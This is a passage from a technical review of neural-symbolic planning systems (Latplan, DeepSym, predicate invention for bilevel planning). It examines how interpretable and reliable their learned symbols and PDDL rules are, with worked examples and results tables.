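The trained encoder turns each pair of images into a pair of codes. The simplest way to get rules is to make each pair of codes into an operator. With four-bit codes, a change from 0011 to 0101 becomes an operator that requires exactly 0011, turns the second bit on and turns the third off. A standard planner can use these operators directly, but each one applies in only one state. To cover the whole 8-puzzle, Asai and Fukunaga had to supply all 967,680 possible transitions. The planner then solved even an instance that needs 31 moves, the maximum for the puzzle.

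The second method generalises from 20,000 transitions. Another network receives the codes from before and after a change, chooses one of 128 action labels, and must rebuild the second code from the first code and the label. The label therefore has to carry only the difference between the two codes. Further networks learn to reject impossible moves and states. A search program then applies every label to the current code, discards the rejected results and continues from the rest. It estimates the distance to the goal by counting the bits that differ from the goal's code.

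This method has no written rules, because the effects and preconditions stay inside the networks. Asai and Fukunaga accepted this partly because people might not learn much from a PDDL description anyway if they don't know what its propositions mean.

Asai and Fukunaga tested the second method on 100 problems per puzzle at each of two difficulty levels, with a limit of three minutes per problem. When seven random moves separated the start from the goal, Latplan solved 72 problems with digit tiles and between 94 and 100 with each of the other puzzles. With fourteen moves, it solved 6 with digit tiles, 9 with the mandrill, 29 with the spider, 59 with LightsOut and 75 with a version of LightsOut that used swirled images. The researchers attribute the failures to the time limit, because generating each new state requires many network calls.

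### Watching a plan as pictures

People can inspect Latplan mainly through its decoder. After the search, the decoder turns the code for each step of the plan back into an image, producing a sequence of pictures from start to goal. A person who knows the 8-puzzle can check that each picture shows a legal arrangement and that each step moves one tile, without knowing what any bit in the code means.

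Asai and Fukunaga automated this check with a separate validation program for each puzzle. The programs work on pictures because human knowledge can't directly verify codes that a network has learned without supervision, as Asai and Kajino (2019) explain in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*. Whoever writes a validator must still know the puzzle's rules. Asai and Fukunaga hope such systems will be useful in environments that nobody understands yet, but there a person could judge only whether the pictures look plausible.

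A sharp decoded image is weak evidence that the state it shows is possible. Asai and Fukunaga decoded random bit patterns and got blurry images. When they encoded and decoded these images again, the blur disappeared because the network removes it as noise. One sequence of repeated encoding and decoding settled on a clear image of a puzzle with two 1-tiles, which is an impossible state.

Decoding also does not show what each bit means, since every bit may contribute to every part of the picture. An inspector could try to isolate one bit's effect by flipping it in the code for a known state and decoding the result. If the picture stays the same across many states, the decoder probably does not use the bit. If the picture changes, the inspector learns how the decoder uses the bit in that state.

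However, the change may not show what the bit stands for. An invented code for a three-by-three LightsOut puzzle shows why. Every arrangement of the nine lights has exactly one set of buttons that turns them all off (order doesn't matter, and pressing a button twice has no effect). The code has one bit per button, and each bit is 1 if its button belongs to that set.

The encoder sets the top left button's bit to 1 when an odd number of these five lights are on: top left, top right, middle right, bottom left and bottom middle. Flipping the bit and decoding always switches the same three lights, the one in the top left corner and its two neighbours, so an inspector might name the bit after that corner. Only the corner light belongs to both groups. A bit's effect on the decoded image can differ this much from the condition that sets it, even when both networks work perfectly.

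The test that Marconato and colleagues describe goes in the other direction, from a human concept to the code. Switching on only the top left light and encoding the new image changes five of the nine bits, so the code doesn't have a separate bit for that light. This test is harder to run on the 8-puzzle, because moving one tile always moves something else.

Flipping bits has another problem in the 8-puzzle. A 36-bit code has about 69 billion possible patterns. If each arrangement had exactly one code, only about one pattern in 189,000 would represent a real arrangement. A single flip can easily produce a pattern that the encoder never outputs. The decoder's picture of that pattern reflects how the network handles unfamiliar input.

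### Bits that change when the scene does not

Asai and Kajino found a more basic problem, which they call the symbol stability problem. The same scene, or two images of it that look identical to a person, can produce different codes. Some of the variation comes from the random noise in the Gumbel units. The rest comes from noise in the image, which can push a unit across its threshold if it was already close. Bits that the decoder ignores are especially prone to vary, since their values don't affect the reconstruction.

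The decoded pictures would look right to a person, but a planner compares codes exactly. If the goal image encodes to 0110 and every route to that scene ends in 0111, the planner will report that the goal is unreachable, although the codes differ only in an ignored bit. In less severe cases, it explores the same scene several times under different codes.

The usual training objective for this kind of autoencoder makes the problem worse because it includes a term that pulls each bit towards an equal chance of being 0 or 1 unless the image gives a reason to set it. Asai and Kajino discovered that Latplan's source code had this term with the opposite sign, so training had been pushing bits away from randomness. They concluded that this mistake was essential to the system's early success.

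Their remedy has two parts. After training, they remove the Gumbel noise, so that identical images always get identical codes. During training, they add a penalty for every bit that is 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \alpha \sum_n b_n$$

Here $b_n$ is the value of bit $n$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A bit that doesn't help reconstruction now settles at 0.

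To measure stability, they encoded each of 100 images 100 times with fresh noise and computed the variance of each bit, which would be 0.25 for a fair coin toss. For 100-bit codes of the digit puzzle, the average variance was 0.084 with the usual objective, as if about a third of the bits were coin tosses and the rest never changed. It was 0.0086 with Latplan's accidental version and 0.0000037 with the penalty.

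The penalty also reduced the number of bits that ever became 1. With 1,000 bits available for the digit puzzle, the original network used all of them and the penalised one used 68, which leaves far fewer for a reader to explain. For LightsOut with 16 lights and 100 available bits, the penalised network used exactly 16, the smallest possible number. This doesn't prove that each bit stands for one light, because a code built from exclusive-ors of several lights could also use 16 bits.

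Asai and Kajino then tested planning with every possible transition supplied, so that only the quality of the codes mattered. On clean images, both networks solved all 100 problems across five puzzles. With Gaussian noise added to the start and goal images, the original network solved 6 problems with 100-bit codes, and the penalised one solved 33. With 64-bit codes, the original solved 6 and the penalised one 48.

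These are large gains, but more than half the noisy problems remained unsolved. With 100-bit codes, the penalised network solved none of the 20 noisy digit puzzles. The variance measure can't rule out such failures, because it compares noisy copies with one another, not with the clean image. A code that noise shifts consistently still counts as stable. Stability is also weak evidence that a bit is meaningful, since a bit that is always 0 is perfectly stable.

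### Forcing the rules into a simple form

Latplan's second method no longer used written rules. Asai and Muise (2020) restored them in *Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors* by restricting what the network can learn. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further in a longer paper, also called *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*. The restriction comes from STRIPS, a basic planning language in which each action turns one fixed list of bits on and another off.

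An unrestricted network can make an action's effect on one bit depend on all the others, and written rules for such effects can become too large for a planner to process. The restricted network computes each new bit from only its old value and a number that depends on the action:

$$z' = \text{step}\big(m(z) + e_a\big)$$

The function $m$ turns the old bit $z$ into an ordinary number, with a higher value for 1 than for 0. The number $e_a$ is the learned effect of action $a$ on this bit, and the step function outputs 1 for anything above zero. Suppose $m$ turns 0 into −1 and 1 into +1:

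- An effect of +3 gives 2 or 4, so the bit always ends up as 1.
- An effect of −3 gives −4 or −2, so it always ends up as 0.
- An effect of +0.5 gives −0.5 or 1.5, so it keeps its old value.

No single effect value $e_a$ can flip the bit in both directions, because $-1 + e_a$ would have to be above zero and $+1 + e_a$ below it. A program can therefore read each action's effects from the trained network and write them as PDDL. The 2021 version learns preconditions by applying the same mechanism in reverse, predicting the earlier code from the later one.

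The encoder trains together with these rules, so the codes also adapt to the restriction. The guarantee can fail when training reverses the order of $m$ for some bit, which makes an action flip that bit. The export program then splits the action into two versions, and the number of versions doubles with each further flipped bit. This was usually rare, but in one model of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the splitting increased the number of actions from 1,115 to 47,451.

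Asai and colleagues tested the restricted system on seven sets of 40 problems, with networks that had 50, 100 or 300 bits available. The results below are for the planning method that found the most valid plans:

| Problem set | Plans found | Valid when decoded | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking cylinders) | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| LightsOut, 25 lights | 40 | 40 | 40 |
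| LightsOut, swirled image | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15-puzzle, mandrill photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| 8-puzzle, digits, standard goal | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, digits, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 270 | 256 | 167 |

Fourteen plans followed the learned rules exactly but still produced invalid pictures, so checking the plans against the PDDL file would not have caught any of them. The totals are also somewhat inflated, because Asai and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the most valid plans for each puzzle.

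They also replaced the penalty on 1s with a related preference, built into the training objective, for bits that are usually 0. The preference helped only slightly in this version, raising the number of valid plans from 248 to 256 on clean images and from 236 to 238 on noisy ones.

### Whether simpler rules are easier to understand

The STRIPS restriction can favour codes that people would find natural. Suppose an action inflates small objects in the earlier example of marbles and crates. Code A, which has separate bits for "round" and "large", needs only one operator, which turns "large" on. In code B, inflation also flips the exclusive-or bit, so the action needs two operators. Pressure to keep rules simple may therefore push a network towards code A.

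In LightsOut, by contrast, the code with simpler rules is harder to read. With one bit for each light, pressing the centre of a three-by-three grid flips five bits, which takes 32 operators, and the whole puzzle takes 128. The invented code with one bit for each button needs only 18, each with a single condition and a single effect, because pressing a button flips only its own bit. But nobody can tell a bit's value by glancing at the picture. Choosing bits to keep the rules simple tends to produce bits that match what the actions change, which helps a reader only when the actions are as convenient as the skills of Konidaris and colleagues' robot.

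The PDDL files that Latplan produced are complex by human standards. A hand-written model of the 8-puzzle needs 192 specific moves, one for each tile and pair of neighbouring squares. The learned model for the digit puzzle has 1,665 operators with an average of 59 preconditions each. The average for LightsOut is 149, largely because the operators repeatedly require unused bits to be false. A program could delete those conditions, but the remaining ones would still refer to propositions with names like `z36`.

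Standard planning heuristics, which estimate the distance to a goal from the structure of the rules, reduced the number of states the planner had to examine. Asai and colleagues suggest that the learned models may share properties with human-designed ones, or that the heuristics may also work on less human-like models.

The bits also apply only to the setting they were learned in. Latplan has no symbols for objects, so adding a block to Blocksworld requires training a new model from scratch. A reader who has worked out what some of the old bits mean then has to start again.

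## Object categories learned by predicting the effects of actions

DeepSym's bits only have to predict the effects of the robot's actions, so they should be fewer than Latplan's and closer to the properties a person would mention when handling an object. The simulated robot can poke an object from the front, side or above, or stack one object on another. Ahmetoglu and colleagues gave it balls, cubes, cups, upright cylinders and horizontal cylinders, each in ten sizes between 10 and 20 centimetres. The encoder compresses a depth image of the object into bits, and the decoder uses them to predict the effect of an action.

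### Choosing the number of bits

A search procedure sets the number of bits. It trains the network five times with one bit and five times with two, and compares the prediction errors using Welch's t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is large relative to the variation between runs:

$$t = \frac{\bar{E}_k - \bar{E}_{k+1}}{\sqrt{(s_k^2 + s_{k+1}^2)/5}}$$

Here $\bar{E}_k$ is the average error with $k$ bits, and $s_k^2$ is the variance of that error across the five runs. If the extra bit lowers the error significantly, the search tries another one. Otherwise it stops and keeps $k$ bits.

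The search stopped at two bits for single objects. For stacking, Ahmetoglu and colleagues froze the first encoder and trained a second one on pairs of images. The second encoder only has to add information missing from the object codes, and the search for its size stopped at one bit.

This procedure favours short codes, because five runs may be too few to detect a small improvement. Short codes are easier to read, but the search may drop a distinction that matters in only a few interactions.

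### Comparing the codes with human categories

Two bits give four codes. To find out what they stood for, Ahmetoglu and colleagues counted how often each type of object received each code. The result is a contingency table, here in percentages averaged over ten training runs:

| Object | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cube | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
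| Upright cylinder | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lying cylinder | 0.4 | 3.1 | 93.0 | 3.4 |
| Cup | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

On average, 98.5% of objects fell into the expected category, meaning the one that most objects of their type fall into. The figure therefore measures how consistently the network sorts objects, but not whether a name like "rollable" is right for a category.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In one, the middle layer produced continuous numbers, and a clustering algorithm divided them into four groups after training. This approach put 88.3% of objects in the expected category. It often grouped lying cylinders with balls. The figure for cups varied widely between runs, so it apparently put most of the cups with the cubes in some runs.

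The other alternative was an autoencoder with a two-bit code, trained to reconstruct the depth image as Latplan does. It put 86.5% of cups and 60.6% of balls into the same category, and no category contained mainly one type of object. This is a harsh test for an autoencoder, because two bits are too few to encode a depth image. The result shows that reconstruction makes poor use of a very short code, but a longer code might well separate the types.

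The decoder's predictions also help in interpreting a code. Four codes and three ways of poking give twelve predicted effects, each a short list of physical quantities such as distance moved and change in force. If a code means "rollable", the decoder should predict that a poke from the side moves the object a long way. These predictions complement the contingency table, which shows which objects get each code.

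### Distinctions the robot has no use for

Cubes and upright cylinders share a code although their depth images look different. Both respond the same way to every poke, so separating them wouldn't improve the predictions. The object codes also ignore size, which hardly changes the result of a poke and began to matter only when the robot learned to stack.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues consider this desirable, since the robot learns only what its actions require. But the categories therefore depend on the robot's abilities and may leave out properties that matter to a person reading the code. The recorded effects don't include damage, for instance, so the robot isn't trained to distinguish a fragile object from a sturdy one that moves in the same way.

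In a test on the 8-puzzle, the system received an image of the board, slid a tile and predicted which pixels would change. The change depends only on where the empty square is and which digits are next to it, so a code can leave out the arrangement of the other digits. The empty square has two neighbours in a corner, three at an edge and four in the centre, which gives 4 × 56 + 4 × 336 + 1,680 = 3,248 possible local arrangements. Twelve bits are enough to distinguish these, and Ahmetoglu and colleagues provided 13.

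To interpret the codes, the researchers encoded 100,000 random boards and averaged all the images that shared a code. Each of the nine most common codes represented one position of the empty square and nothing else. Together they accounted for 41.5% of the boards, so the codes often left out even the neighbouring digits. With more bits, the network learned all the local arrangements.

The plans have the same gap. Given a picture of a complete arrangement as its goal, the system produced a plan that moved the empty square to the right place but disregarded most of the other tiles. Judged only by the position of the empty square, 88% to 93% of plans succeeded, compared with 10% to 24% for random moves. A plan could therefore satisfy the symbolic goal while most of the board was wrong, and a person who read only the PPDDL file, with its predicates `z0` to `z12`, could not detect the error.

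### A size comparison with an exception

The bit for stacking depends on two objects and their sizes, so a table of object types can't describe it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues drew a grid of 25 small plots, one for each combination of upper and lower type. The horizontal position shows the size of the lower object, the vertical position shows the size of the upper one, and the colour shows the value of the bit. This input sweep resembles the knob test that Marconato and colleagues describe, because it changes one property while holding the others fixed.

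In some plots where the lower object is a cup, the colour changes along a roughly straight line. The bit is 1 when the cup is larger than the object above it and the object drops inside. Otherwise the object rests on the rim. The researchers describe the bit as a "larger than" relation.

The plots with a cup on top contain another, unexpected boundary. The bit is 1 when the upper cup is smaller than a certain size. Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked the training data and found that a small cup barely moves the object it lands on. The decoder has to predict the movement of both objects, so information about the cup's size is useful too.

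The bit therefore combines at least two conditions, and "larger than" describes only one of them. Someone who tested that name by dropping balls and cubes into cups would have accepted it and then misread the rules about cups placed on other things. The same problem arose with code B in the example of marbles and crates, where the name "round" fitted every small object.

The sweep exposed the exception because a simulator can cover every combination, which comes to 2,500 pairs with ten sizes of each type. But a sweep only tests the properties it varies, so these plots wouldn't show whether the bit also depended on how far off-centre the upper object was.

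### Turning the network into 24 rules

The decision tree for stacking takes five bits as input, two for each object and one for the pair. It is five levels deep, has 24 leaves and predicts the right effect category 94.8% of the time. Each leaf must cover at least 100 training examples, which prevents rules based on only a few cases.

A lookup table for all combinations of five bits would have 32 rows, only eight more than the tree's 24 paths. With 24 leaves, the tree must test all five bits on between 16 and 22 of those paths. Distillation makes what the network learned explicit here but hardly simplifies it.

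The quality of the rules depends a lot on the network. *Deep Symbol Generation and Rule Learning* (Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used a hard threshold instead of the Gumbel-sigmoid. Its codes put 90.8% of objects in the expected category, but the tree predicted individual effect categories with only 42.1% accuracy. Merging similar effects raised this to 75.0%.

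The decoder gives exactly one output for each combination of bits, so a tree that copied it perfectly would have a probability of 1 at the end of any path that tests all five. The example path tests all five but has a probability of 0.959, presumably because the rules reflect what happened in individual trials, including those in which an encoder assigned the wrong bit. Ahmetoglu and colleagues say that errors in comparing two objects appear in the rules as uncertainty about the environment. A reader therefore can't tell from a rule's probability whether towers sometimes fall or the robot sometimes misjudges a cup. The operators of Konidaris and colleagues' robot had the same problem.

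Ahmetoglu and colleagues wrote much of what a person can easily read in the finished file. The training data contain only single actions, so the learned rules don't represent towers. The researchers therefore added predicates for the height of the tower (`H1` to `H7`) and the number of objects in it (`S1` to `S7`), with special actions that count upwards. Two more predicates, `aux-height` and `aux-instack`, record whether an object landed on top of another or inside it, based on a threshold the researchers chose. A goal such as "height three with four objects" is clear, but it contains no learned symbols.

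### Building towers

For each kind of model, the researchers trained ten and tested the one with the most accurate tree on 20 random problems. With DeepSym's symbols, the planner found a workable plan for 95% of the problems, and the robot built the required tower in 70%. With the clustered codes, these figures were 25% and 15%, mainly because the clustering confused cups with other objects. The planner estimated an 80.4% success rate with DeepSym's symbols. Twenty problems are too few to show that this estimate was too high, since 14 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 85%.

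A larger test used four objects and four target heights, with 25 runs for each. Lower towers are harder to build because the robot has to put some objects inside cups.

| Target height | Planner's estimate | Succeeded | Wrong plan after an encoder error | Correct plan, failed in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 86% | 68% | 20% | 12% |
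| 1 | 68% | 32% | 32% | 36% |

Of the 100 runs, 61 succeeded, 21 failed because an encoder misclassified the objects, and 18 failed even though the plan was correct. Most of the encoder errors involved the bit for pairs, whose meaning is also the least clear. The 21 encoder errors were failures of grounding, which nobody could have found by reading the PPDDL file.

For the lowest tower, Ahmetoglu and colleagues note that the planner predicted a 32% failure rate and that 36% of runs failed in execution. This comparison makes the prediction look more accurate than it was, because the 36% is a share of all 25 runs, including eight with incorrect plans. Of the 17 runs with a correct plan, nine (53%) failed. For height three, the planner predicted a 7% failure rate, but six of 20 correct plans (30%) failed.

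### Names added after training

Before averaging the contingency table over ten runs, the researchers had to rename the codes, because a code like (0, 1) can mean "ball" in one run and "cup" in the next. In each run, they gave the name (0, 0) to the code that most balls received, (0, 1) to the code that most cubes received, and so on. Renaming doesn't affect comparisons of whole categories, but it removes any information about single bits.

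In the renamed table, the second bit is 0 for balls and lying cylinders, which roll, and 1 for everything else. A reader could easily conclude that the network had learned a bit for rolling, but the pattern is a product of the naming, and swapping the names of the last two columns would remove it.

The text of the paper also has a list that translates the codes, in order, as "pushable", "rollable in single direction", "pushable and insertable" and "rollable in all directions". The list disagrees with the table on all four codes and probably describes one run before renaming. In that run, the second bit separates things that roll from things that don't. The other bit groups balls with cups, and cubes with lying cylinders, and English has no word for either group. The list in the 2021 draft implies the same two divisions, with the bits in a different order.

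That is weak evidence for a "rolls" bit. Four categories can be split into two pairs in three ways, and any two-bit code uses two of the three, so a bit for rolling would appear by chance in two runs out of three.

Single bits matter because the tree tests them one at a time. If a path tests all five bits, a reader can combine them and look up the whole code. Other paths may test only one bit of an object's code, so the condition covers two categories, perhaps "ball or cup".

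The confusion over names also reaches the example rule for stacking, whose bit string, (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), doesn't match its translation into words as a ball on a cup. Ahmetoglu and colleagues state that the string describes the upper object first. With two possible orders and two sets of names, the string has four readings:

| | Names from the table | Names from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Upper object first | Lying cylinder on a cup | Cup on a ball |
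| Lower object first | Cup on a lying cylinder | Ball on a cup |

Only "ball on a cup" agrees with the translation. The 2021 draft supports this reading. Its example has a similar string with the same stated order, but its printed PPDDL operator requires the object below to have the string's first pair of digits. If the later version used the same convention, the rule is about a ball on a cup, and the simplified operator `stack-1` near the beginning, which follows the order stated in the paper, has the two objects' codes swapped.

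The mismatch survived from the draft into the revised paper because the planner never uses the names, so a wrong name doesn't make it fail. Swapping two bits in the operator itself would have made towers fall, and someone would have noticed. Names added after training therefore need their own test. The simplest is to store the names in a file with the trained network, run the encoder on a few labelled objects, and check that each object gets the code its name implies.

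### Codes and relations for several objects

DeepSym needs a separate network for each number of objects. In *Learning Multi-Object Symbols for Manipulation with Attentive Deep Effect Predictors*, Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2022) removed this limit with self-attention, a type of network layer in which each object's representation depends on those of the others. Their simulated robot moved up to three cubes and sticks between six positions. The network encoded each object in eight bits, and 35 of the 256 possible codes covered 95% of the training set.

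The researchers interpreted these codes by averaging depth images, as in the 8-puzzle. The codes reflected where an object was, how high it was and whether another object covered it. The code 00011011 occurred for both cubes and sticks when something lay on top of them. The researchers took it to mean "not graspable", since the robot can't pick up a covered object.

The name "covered" would fit the same examples. The camera looks straight down, so the objects the robot can't reach are also the ones the camera can't see properly. A tester could choose between the two names by gluing an uncovered cube to the table. The robot couldn't lift it, but the encoder receives only the image and would almost certainly give it the code of an ordinary cube.

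In this network the relations between objects remained hidden in continuous attention weights. Ahmetoglu, Celik and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Predictive Relational Object Symbols with Symbolic Attentive Layers*, describe them as opaque to the user. They made the weights discrete. Their network computes two vectors for every object, a query $q$ and a key $k$, and the relation between objects $i$ and $j$ is

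$$r_{ij} = \text{GumbelSigmoid}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The result is 0 or 1, so it works like a predicate with two places, such as r(block1, block2). The network has four sets of these vectors and therefore four relations. On scenes with two to four blocks, its average error in predicting effects was 1.35 centimetres, compared with 2.38 for an adapted DeepSym and 1.86 for the network with hidden relations.

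To interpret the symbols, the researchers plotted the positions of the objects that activated them. The code 0101 occurred only for long blocks. Two codes occurred for short blocks below the object that the robot was about to pick up, and three others mainly for short blocks above it. Positions are measured from that object, so a block's code can change when the robot decides to grasp a different object. The codes therefore partly describe an object's relation to the robot's next action, although they look like properties of the object.

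Only one of the four relations had a clear interpretation. It holds when two blocks line up along one axis of the table, which in this setup happens mostly when they are in the same stack. The other three were active over a wide range of distances, and Ahmetoglu and colleagues suggest that they may be less important. The plots can't establish this, because a relation that depends on a combination of distance and block type would look scattered in a plot of distance alone. A better test would be to set each relation to 0 and measure how much worse the predictions become.

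### From relations to planning rules

A year later, Ahmetoglu, Oztop and Ugur (2024), in *Symbolic Manipulation Planning with Discovered Object and Relational Predicates*, converted object and relational symbols into PDDL rules and used them to plan with boxes of different sizes. Their system learned, for example, that when the robot picks up a larger box, the boxes on top of it move with it.

This method groups recorded transitions by their initial symbols and action, then turns each group into one operator without using a decision tree. The precondition is the complete symbolic description of the scene, and the effect is the most frequent result. With four bits per object and four relations, as in the 2023 network, a scene with four blocks has 16 object bits and 64 relation bits, so its precondition would list 80 true-or-false conditions, compared with at most five in DeepSym's rules. The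 operators also don't show which conditions matter, whereas the decision tree was an attempt to identify them.

*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, March 2026) kept all the recorded results with their frequencies. If 40 of 50 matching transitions ended one way and 10 another, the operator gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. This raised the planner's success rate from 62% to 72% on problems made with one action, and from 22% to 29% on problems made with five.

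Planning with the symbols alone failed on most longer problems, often because the robot had never recorded a transition that the plan needed. Dogangun and colleagues therefore trained a twin of the network without the binary restriction. The twin predicts effects with an error of 2.01 centimetres, compared with 3.34 for the symbolic network, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the restriction loses. The twin simulates each symbolic plan before the robot carries it out, and if no plan passes, a slower search uses the twin's predictions directly (a form of bilevel planning).

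Plans that passed the check succeeded 94.2% of the time, and plans that it rejected would have failed 90.9% of the time. A person can follow the operators, but the check relies on continuous activations that nobody has named, so they can't see why a plan was judged likely to work. Dogangun and colleagues don't report the number of operators or interpret individual symbols, so the paper doesn't show how readable the rules still are.

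### Learning symbols for actions as well

In all these systems, people supplied the actions. *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (Kilic, Kartal and colleagues, July 2026) describes a network that learns categories of action too. A simulated robot pushed, or picked up and moved, five kinds of object in random directions. One encoder turns the object's depth image into three bits, which allows eight object symbols, and another turns the movement of the robot's joints into five bits, which allows 32 action symbols. The decoder predicts the whole course of the effect, including the object's path, the force at the wrist and contact inside the gripper.

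Training has two stages. The network first uses some of the action bits to predict only force and contact, which is enough to separate pushing from picking up. It then uses all the bits and also predicts the object's path, which separates the directions. This order favors an encoding in which the early bits represent the kind of action and the later ones its direction. It is one of the few features in this line of work that could make single bits easier to name. Kilic and colleagues also found that it made training more stable.

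The system uses five action bits because four gave clearly worse plans and six made the search slower. It stores the predicted path for every combination of object and action symbol, at most 256 in total, and searches for a sequence of paths that leads to the goal. It does not write PDDL rules yet. A person can read these paths more easily than bit codes because each path is a line through space. Plots for the cube show that some action symbols slide it across the table in various directions and others lift it first. The same action symbol may have a different effect on a long block that the gripper can't grasp from that side.

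Kilic and colleagues then gave the robot five new objects, including a torus (a ring) and a T-shaped block, and compared two ways of assigning each one a symbol. The first used the encoder, which classified the torus as a ball from its depth image. The second used three random trials with each object and chose the symbol whose predicted effects best matched what happened. It classified the torus as a cube, because the torus didn't roll freely. Both methods matched the T-shaped block to a long block, but in different orientations. Symbols assigned from effects led to more successful stacking and slightly more accurate placement on the table, though the evidence for the difference in placement was borderline (p = 0.05).

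One advantage of symbols learned from effects is that people can check whether a symbol is true of an object without first agreeing on what to call the symbol. They can poke the object a few times and compare the result with the prediction. These checks can also reveal bad names. "Cube" suited the symbol while cubes were the only objects that had it, but once a torus has it too, a name like "slides without rolling" is more accurate.

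In DeepSym and its 2022 and 2023 successors, the researchers who built the networks also named the symbols. Neither of the 2026 papers includes a test with other readers. Researchers could easily run one by giving outsiders the list of names and asking them to predict the codes of new objects, or by showing them an operator and asking which of several pairs of objects it applies to. Ahmetoglu and colleagues' rule about the ball and the cup would make a good first question.

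## Predicates built from a readable formula language

DeepSym's codes were named only after training, and the names later stopped matching the codes. Developers can avoid this by requiring every predicate to be a short formula over quantities that already have names. Each predicate's definition is then part of the model, and anyone can look it up. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for simulated robots.

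Their robot starts with much more than DeepSym's. Its state is a list of objects with named features. In the Blocks domain, for example, each block has three position coordinates and a bit for whether the robot is grasping it, and the robot has a hand position and a value for its finger joints. Engineers also supply controllers such as Pick and Stack, a simulator that computes exactly what each action does, and the predicates needed to state goals. In Blocks these are On and OnTable, which can describe a finished tower but not whether the robot's hand is free. The system must invent the missing predicates using 50 to 200 demonstrations of solved tasks.

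### Planning on two levels

Bilevel planning divides the work between a search over symbols and a search over numbers:

1. The planner lists the predicates that are true at the start and searches for a sequence of operators that reaches the goal, such as "pick up b2, stack it on b3". This is the abstract plan.
2. For each operator, a small neural network called a sampler proposes the missing numbers, for example the exact spot where the robot should put a block down.
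3. The simulator computes the result. The planner evaluates all predicates on the new state and compares them with the ones the operator predicted. If they differ, it draws new numbers, and after a fixed number of failures it goes back a step.
4. If no numbers work, the planner tries the next abstract plan.

Because of this check, the operators can guarantee less than those of Konidaris and colleagues. Silver and colleagues require only that an operator's predicted effect can happen from at least one state with some choice of numbers. A reader can therefore learn from the operators which steps the robot will consider, but not which ones will work.

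The difference is large in a domain called Tools, where a screwdriver has to match the shape of the screw and no available formula can express that. The planner solved 96.8% of the tasks when it could try up to 1,000 abstract plans per task, but 42.8% when it could try only the first plan that followed the rules.

### How the system generates formulas

A grammar, meaning a set of rules for building formulas, produces the candidates:

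- The simplest formulas compare one feature of one object with a constant, as in `?x.pose_z <= 0.875`. The constants come from the range of values in the demonstrations. The grammar tries the midpoint first, then the quarter points, then the eighths.
- "Not" can go in front of any of these formulas or of a goal predicate.
- "For all" can range over every object in a formula or over all but one, as in "for all blocks x, x is not on y".
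- "Not" can also go in front of a "for all" formula.

Each formula has a penalty. A comparison with the midpoint has a penalty of 0, one with a quarter point has a penalty of 1, and each "not" or "for all" adds 1. The system generates 200 candidates in order of increasing penalty and drops any formula that has the same truth value as an earlier one in every recorded state.

The grammar has no "or" and can't combine two features. If roundness and size are separate features, it therefore can't express a predicate like the first bit of code B, which is the exclusive-or of "round" and "large". This restriction nearly guarantees the first condition that Marconato and colleagues set for alignment, but only because people chose the features.

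### Choosing formulas by planning time

The best way to judge a set of predicates would be to train the samplers and measure how fast the robot plans, but that takes too long to repeat for every candidate. Silver and colleagues estimate the planning time from the demonstrations instead. For each training task, the system runs only the symbolic search and assigns every abstract plan $\hat\pi$ a probability of working:

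$$P(\hat\pi) = (1-\epsilon)\,\epsilon^{\,|\text{length}(\hat\pi) - \text{length}(\pi^*)|}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrated plan and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001. The formula makes a plan as long as the demonstration almost certain to work and gives a plan one action shorter a chance of about 1 in 100,000, on the assumption that the demonstrator would have used a shorter plan if there were one. The estimated time combines these probabilities with the number of states the search creates, a fixed amount for each plan it tries, and a large penalty if no plan is likely to work.

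The system starts with the goal predicates and keeps adding the formula that lowers the estimate most, until none helps. Silver and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which b1 must end up on b2 and b2 on b3, while b4 is in the way on top of b2:

| Predicates available | What the search proposes | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| On, OnTable | Stack b2 and b1 without picking them up | 2 |
| plus "Holding" | Pick up each block first, but ignore b4 | 4 |
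| plus "NothingAbove" | Pick up b4, then pick up b2 while still holding b4 | 5 |
| plus "HandEmpty" | Put b4 down before picking up b2 | 6 |

The names in quotation marks are the researchers' interpretations. The system has only formulas, which it selects for making abstract plans the right length and quick to find. The score includes a small penalty that favours simpler formulas, but it does not favour formulas that people have a word for.

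### How the operators follow from the predicates

Once the predicates are fixed, the system rewrites each recorded transition as the predicates that were true before and after it. It replaces particular objects with variables, groups transitions that used the same controller and had the same effects, and turns each group into one operator. An operator's preconditions are the predicates that were true of the objects involved before every transition in its group.

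Silver and colleagues give a toy example in which a robot picks up a purple object from one stack and a red one from another. "Purple" and "red" each hold in only one of the two transitions, so neither becomes a precondition of the learned operator. If both objects had been purple, the operator would have required the object to be purple.

The real results also contain such coincidences. In PickPlace1D, where a robot moves blocks along a line to cover targets, the learned operator for picking up a block requires that the block is not on any target. Silver and colleagues call this precondition sensible, because moving a block that already covers its target is pointless. But a reader could easily mistake it for a physical limit, when it only describes what the demonstrator did. If a task began with a block on the wrong target, the learned operators would offer no way to remove it.

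### Testing the name "Holding"

In their overview of Blocks, Silver and colleagues write that the learned predicates P1 to P4 intuitively represent Holding, NotHolding, HandEmpty and NothingAbove. Their appendix prints the formulas from one training run, where the numbering is different. This table matches the names to those formulas:

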